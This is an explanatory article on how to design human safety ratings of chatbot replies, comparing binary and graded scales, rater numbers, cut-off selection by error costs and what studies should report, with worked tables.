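When a policy leads to a yes-or-no action, a binary question gives the moderator the label directly, so nobody has to work out later which ratings meant "remove". It also makes raters decide which side of the policy's boundary each item falls on, a decision they could avoid by giving a rating of 2 out of 4.

*Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025), a hamel.dev advice page for engineers, recommends starting with pass-or-fail labels. Its reasons are that annotators hide uncertainty in the middle of a scale, disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and waste time debating it. The page bases these claims on practical experience and gives no data for them.

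Survey research supports the claim that binary scales are faster to use. Dolnicar, Grün and Leisch (2011), in *Quick, simple and reliable*, had 148 students judge six fast-food chains on eleven attributes, such as "greasy" and "convenient". The students gave binary answers first and used a six-point scale a week later. The binary questionnaire took four minutes on average, compared with six minutes for the six-point version. Practice should have made the second questionnaire faster, so the order probably doesn't explain the gap. About 70% of the students found the binary version easy, compared with 45% for the six-point version.

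Dolnicar and Leisch (2012), in *One legacy of Mazanec*, gave each answer format to a separate group of 100 people. People answered faster in the binary format than on a seven-point scale, and their answers were more stable and had higher concurrent validity, meaning they agreed more closely with a related measure taken at the same time. In a comparison by Dolnicar and Grün, people also completed the binary format faster, but they found all the formats equally simple and pleasant.

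The evidence on reliability is weaker. In a follow-up to the 2011 study, students who used the same format twice repeated 88.9% of their "yes" answers, whether the format was binary or six-point. But Dolnicar and colleagues split the six-point answers at the midpoint before comparing them, so the figure doesn't show how often students repeated the same rating. The students were also giving opinions about fast food, which is a more familiar task for most people than judging chatbot replies.

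### The case for a graded scale

A graded scale shows disagreements on either side of the policy line and records severity, which helps a developer decide what to fix first. It also lets the developer change the cut-off after collecting the ratings. If a company tightens its policy for teenage users, it can recode graded ratings at a lower point in minutes, although it should check the new cut-off on a sample. With binary labels, it would have to ask raters again. This flexibility is even more useful in a public dataset, because its users will have different policies.

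Critics object that the difference between neighbouring points on a rating scale is arbitrary. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) partly tests this by checking how large a difference in risk scores has to be before people agree with it. The dataset contains 1.5 million examples, each an image, a user's request about an image, or a chatbot's response. The researchers placed the examples on five levels from "safe core" to "unsafe core" and trained guard models, which screen content for safety. A guard model predicts a probability for each level, averages the levels weighted by those probabilities, and rescales the average to a risk score from 0 to 100.

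Five people then compared 600 pairs of items and either chose the riskier one or called the pair a tie. The first column below gives the difference between the two risk scores. The last column leaves out ties.

| Gap in risk score | Agreed with the scores | Tie | Chose the opposite order | Agreement without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 5 | 34.4% | 37.5% | 28.1% | 55% |
| 5 to 15 | 52.5% | 27.8% | 19.7% | 73% |
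| 15 to 30 | 86.8% | 5.5% | 7.7% | 92% |
| 30 to 50 | 90.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% | 93% |
| 50 or more | 96.6% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 97% |

When the scores were less than 5 points apart, people who saw a difference agreed with the model only slightly more often than chance. Agreement rose sharply once the gap reached 15 points. One level on the five-level scale corresponds to 25 points, so five levels may be about as fine a division as people can confirm. But in a separate check of the dataset's labels, when two items were one level apart, annotators put them in the expected order only 61.8% of the time.

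The levels for requests and responses come from the verdicts of three judge models, so they don't measure severity alone. An item is "unsafe core" if all three models label it unsafe, which means a minor violation that all three label unsafe gets the same level as a dangerous one. The high agreement at large gaps may therefore mostly show that people can tell clear violations from harmless content.

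Guard models trained on the five levels did better than models trained on binary labels, even though the tests required only a judgement of whether content was unsafe. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that moving from binary to graded labels improved the models more than any later change to the training method. The middle levels record disagreement between the judges, so this gain may come from information about doubtful cases rather than about severity.

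### What an answer costs

The fast-food questionnaires contained 66 judgements each, so a binary answer took about 3.6 seconds and a six-point answer about 5.5, or about 50% longer. The relative difference was this large only because there was almost nothing to read.

Safety raters usually have to read or look at something before rating it. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants took about ten seconds per rating and spent a significant part of that reading the caption. *Qistas* (2026), a plan for testing the fairness of language models, allows for 25 judgements an hour, or 144 seconds each. Adding two seconds to a judgement of that length would lengthen it by just over 1%. The real increase could be larger, since a difficult item may also be harder to grade.

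Rating time can depend more on the rater than on the format. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), 15 experts rated paintings from 1 to 5, and their median times ranged from 12 to 46 seconds per painting. A pilot with the intended raters and items will therefore give a better cost estimate than any published figure.

### The statistical price of two answers

Suppose raters' impressions of an item's harm follow a normal distribution with a known spread, and a researcher wants to estimate the mean. A binary question shows only whether each impression is above or below a line. If the line is z standard deviations from the mean, φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at that point, and p is the share of raters above the line, then a binary answer keeps this fraction of the information in an exact measurement:

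information kept = φ(z)² / [p(1 − p)]

The numerator reflects how quickly the share changes when the mean moves, and the denominator is the variance of one answer. For an even split, φ(0) is 0.399 and p is 0.5, so the ratio is 0.399² / 0.25 = 0.64. The researcher therefore needs about 1.6 times as many answers (1/0.64) for the same precision. Besanson and Todeschini (2026), in *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, give the same figure and note that extreme splits usually lose more precision.

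| Answer format | Information kept | Answers needed per exact measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, 50% unsafe | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| Binary, 20% unsafe | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Binary, 10% unsafe | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| Binary, 5% unsafe | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| Five points, each used equally | 0.90 | 1.1 |

The last row matters because the alternative to a binary question is a five-point scale, not an exact measurement. An evenly split binary question needs about 1.4 times as many answers as that scale for the same precision. At the speeds of the fast-food survey, raters could give 1.5 binary answers in the time one six-point answer took, so the two formats would give about equally precise estimates for the same money. If raters spend most of their time reading, the graded scale is clearly cheaper for estimating mean severity.

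These figures contradict the claim on hamel.dev that graded scales need larger samples to detect differences. Recoding graded ratings as binary can't add information. The claim could hold only if people answered a separate binary question much more consistently than they used the scale. This is possible, but the page gives no evidence for it.

The calculation applies to mean severity. A researcher who instead wants to know what share of people would call an item unsafe loses nothing by asking them that directly. To estimate that share from graded ratings, the researcher would need to choose a cut-off, which might be wrong.

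### More raters or more items

The usual three to five binary ratings per item give a very uncertain estimate of the share of people who would call the item "unsafe". The standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is that share and n is the number of raters. For an evenly split item it is 0.22 with 5 raters, 0.11 with 20 and 0.06 with 80. If 40% of a population would call an item unsafe, a majority of five randomly chosen raters will call it unsafe 32% of the time.

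Adding raters to a binary question gives a more precise estimate of the share who answer "unsafe", but only at the cut-off that the question uses. Another thousand binary answers wouldn't show how severe those raters think the harm is, whereas 20 graded ratings would give a rough idea.

For a fixed budget, the best number of raters per item depends on what the team wants to estimate. Suppose a team can afford 1,000 ratings, each from a different person. The share of "unsafe" answers per item averages 40%, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across items.

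| Items | Raters per item | Standard error of the overall unsafe rate | Standard error for one evenly split item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.015 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.024 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.068 | 0.07 |

One rating on each of 1,000 items gives the best estimate of the overall rate but cannot measure disagreement over any item. Fifty ratings on each of 20 items describe those items well, but 20 items are too few to represent a chatbot's behaviour.

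Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, had a different goal, to tell apart two models that predict human ratings. They simulated one model by resampling DICES raters and made a second, worse model by changing 30% of its answers at random. They looked for the smallest number of ratings that would reliably show which model was better. When they measured accuracy on the majority label, they needed 5,000 ratings and got the best result with 40 raters per item. When they compared the full distributions of answers, 1,000 ratings were enough, with 100 raters per item.

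A thousand ratings at 100 per item cover only ten conversations. That can work in a simulation where the worse model's errors are spread randomly across items, but a real model might fail on just one kind of harm, which ten conversations could easily miss. On the toxicity data of Kumar and colleagues, one rating per item was enough for accuracy, so 40 to 100 raters per item isn't a general rule.

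The analysis also has to account for the same people rating many items, because ignoring this makes a result look more certain than it is. When Pandita and colleagues accounted for it in the DICES accuracy comparison, the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.045.

### Formats in between

In policy work, "unsure" answers to a binary question can show which items need a second opinion and which rules need clarifying. Researchers must decide before the analysis how to count these answers, because the choice can change the results considerably. Wang, Zhu and colleagues faced a similar choice with Qwen3Guard, a guard model with three possible verdicts, which they reduced to safe or unsafe in two ways, one loose and one strict. Switching from the loose version to the strict one lowered the model's F1 from 80.8% to 68.2% on one benchmark but raised it from 64.3% to 69.9% on another.

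Several binary questions at different severities can replace a graded scale. Raters might say whether a reply should carry a warning, whether the company should block it, and whether the company should treat it as an emergency. Each question gives the share of "yes" answers at one cut-off, and each cut-off has a practical meaning. The form can stop after the first "no", so raters answer extra questions only about the worse items. The binary checks that hamel.dev suggests instead cover separate components, such as whether a reply includes each of five expected facts. Counting the passes shows how complete a reply is, but not how harmful its failures are.

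Another option is to ask for a binary decision and then a severity score, as in the expert annotation for DICES. This preserves each rater's own judgment of what is unsafe and still shows which violations are worst. Dolnicar and colleagues cite a concern that ordinary graded scales mix the direction of an opinion with its strength, and a two-step question separates them. But if only "unsafe" answers lead to a second question, hurried raters may learn to answer "safe" to avoid it. Asking everyone for a score prevents this and also records mild harm in items rated safe.

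Continuous scores, such as a slider from 0 to 100, add little information to a well-used five-point scale. By the calculation above, they can raise the information kept from 0.90 to 1 at most. Sakaguchi and Van Durme made collecting such scores more efficient by showing raters five items together and choosing items that were uncertain and close in score. Two ratings per item then gave about the same quality as three ratings of items shown separately. Both methods collected 0–100 scores, so the results don't show that a slider is better than five points. Scores without an upper limit seem to be a poor choice. In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), these scores took the most time per question, and many users struggled because they had to remember all their earlier ratings.

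Raters can also compare two items and say which is worse. This avoids differences in how they use a scale, but it requires many comparisons and doesn't show whether either item is acceptable. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the experts took 21 to 28 seconds per pair, about as long as many of them took to rate one painting. The ratings took about 7 hours of expert time, while the comparisons took 108.

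### Setting a cut-off

A cut-off should reflect the cost of each kind of mistake. If a system acts on the labels, a cut-off that is too high lets harmful replies through, and one that is too low makes the system refuse harmless requests. Let q be the probability that a reply with a given rating is really harmful under the policy. Blocking the reply is worthwhile when the expected cost of missing harm exceeds the expected cost of a false refusal:

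q × cost of missed harm > (1 − q) × cost of false refusal

This is the same as:

q > cost of false refusal / (cost of false refusal + cost of missed harm)

If a missed harm is four times as bad as a false refusal, the system should block replies whose probability of harm is above 20%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

To estimate q, the developer needs a careful review of some items at each rating. In the hypothetical example below, raters scored 1,000 replies from 0 to 4, and a policy team then reviewed every reply.

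| Median rating | Replies | Harmful on review | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 6 | 1% |
| 1 | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 2 | 120 | 48 | 40% |
| 3 | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| 4 | 30 | 29 | 97% |

The next table shows what happens at each cut-off, counting a false refusal as a cost of 1.

| Cut-off | Unsafe rate | Missed harms | False refusals | Total cost if a missed harm costs 4 | Total cost if it costs 1 |
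|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 6 | 263 | 287 | 269 |
| 2 | 20% | 26 | 83 | 187 | 109 |
| 3 | 8% | 74 | 11 | 307 | 85 |
| 4 | 3% | 114 | 1 | 457 | 115 |

The best cut-off is 2 if a missed harm is four times as bad as a false refusal, and 3 if they are equally bad. Moving the cut-off from 2 to 3 lowers the reported unsafe rate from 20% to 8% for the same replies and ratings, so a company could look safer by choosing the higher cut-off. In this example, 14.3% of replies are harmful, and neither rate is an estimate of that share.

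The changes can be even larger in real surveys. Besanson and Todeschini asked people how important accuracy was in AI tools for work. Among the 170 people in the main analysis, 24.1% chose "extremely important". Counting "very important" as well raised the share to 67.0%, and adding "moderately important" raised it to 95.3%.

Analysts often use the middle of the scale as the cut-off by default. Dolnicar and colleagues compared each student's graded and binary answers in the fast-food survey and found that the midpoint was the best cut-off for only 59% of the students. For 21%, even "applies a little bit" corresponded to "no". To estimate how many people would call something unsafe, researchers can ask a random subset of raters the binary question and choose the cut-off that best reproduces their answers.

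Developers should choose the cut-off on items they don't use for testing. Wang, Zhu and colleagues did this for their risk scores, using each benchmark's validation set where one existed. This also adjusts the score to each benchmark's definition of "unsafe", which would be harder with a binary prediction.

### Two annotation projects

Dolnicar and colleagues prefer the binary format when the purpose doesn't logically require more than two answers and it is important to keep the survey short. The two projects below differ mainly in whether they need more than two answers.

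In the first project, a company wants to know how often its chatbot breaks a written policy on self-harm. Trained raters should answer a binary question, with an option for cases the policy does not settle, and name the clause each unsafe reply breaks. A severity score for violations would help the company decide what to fix first. Two raters per reply, with a third to resolve disagreements, should usually be enough. Adding raters won't clarify an unclear rule, so if raters keep disagreeing, the company should revise the policy or the training.

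The company should spend the rest of its budget on more replies. If 5% of 1,000 randomly chosen replies break the policy, the standard error of that rate is about 0.7 percentage points. Two judgements per reply would take 80 hours at the pace in *Qistas*. The plan in that paper saves time by having two people rate every response in one class but only a sample of the others. It still requires 14,400 judgements, or about 576 hours of work, for twelve systems, and the paper lists reductions that would cut the total to about 360 hours.

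In the second project, researchers want to know how harmful a country's population finds 300 chatbot replies. Crowd raters should use a five-point scale with a short description of each point, and the question should say whose harm they are judging. With 80 raters per reply, the project needs 24,000 ratings, which would take about 67 hours at ten seconds each but 960 hours at the pace in *Qistas*. The length of the replies therefore affects the budget far more than the number of points on the scale.

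Comparing groups requires still more raters. If two groups are each evenly split on a reply, the standard error of the difference between their shares is 0.16 with 20 raters per group and 0.10 with 50. Researchers who can't recruit enough raters should compare groups across many replies and avoid claims about single replies.

Study designers also have to decide how many replies each person rates. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) derives a bound on the error of a model that learns individual preferences. For a fixed number of ratings, the bound is lowest when each rating comes from a different person. But one rating can't show whether a person tends to use the ends or the middle of a scale. A reasonable compromise is to recruit many raters and give each a small set of replies, including a few that everyone rates.

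For this second project, the main result should be the full distribution of ratings, and the researchers may not need a cut-off. If a developer later wants to act on the data, it can set both a minimum score and a minimum share of raters, such as blocking any reply that at least 20% of raters score 3 or higher. The fasting advice from the first example would just qualify for blocking under that rule, although most raters gave it a 0 or a 1.

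### What to report

Readers can only compare results across formats if a report includes the following:

- **Wording.** Give the exact question, the label on every answer, the instructions, and the meaning of "unsure". State whether raters answered a binary question or an analyst recoded their ratings.
- **Raw ratings.** Publish every rating with an anonymous identifier for the rater, so that others can apply a different cut-off or study how people used the scale. If privacy prevents this, publish the number of ratings at each point for every item.
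- **Cut-off.** Say who chose it, on what data and for what reason. Also say whether it applies to individual ratings or to an item's mean or median.
- **Agreement statistic.** Name the coefficient and its distance function or weights, and give a confidence interval.
- **Results at other cut-offs.** Besanson and Todeschini recommend reporting binary and ordinal results side by side. People in their survey cared more about accuracy at work than in personal life at every cut-off, but the gap was 15, 34 or 24 percentage points depending on which one they used.
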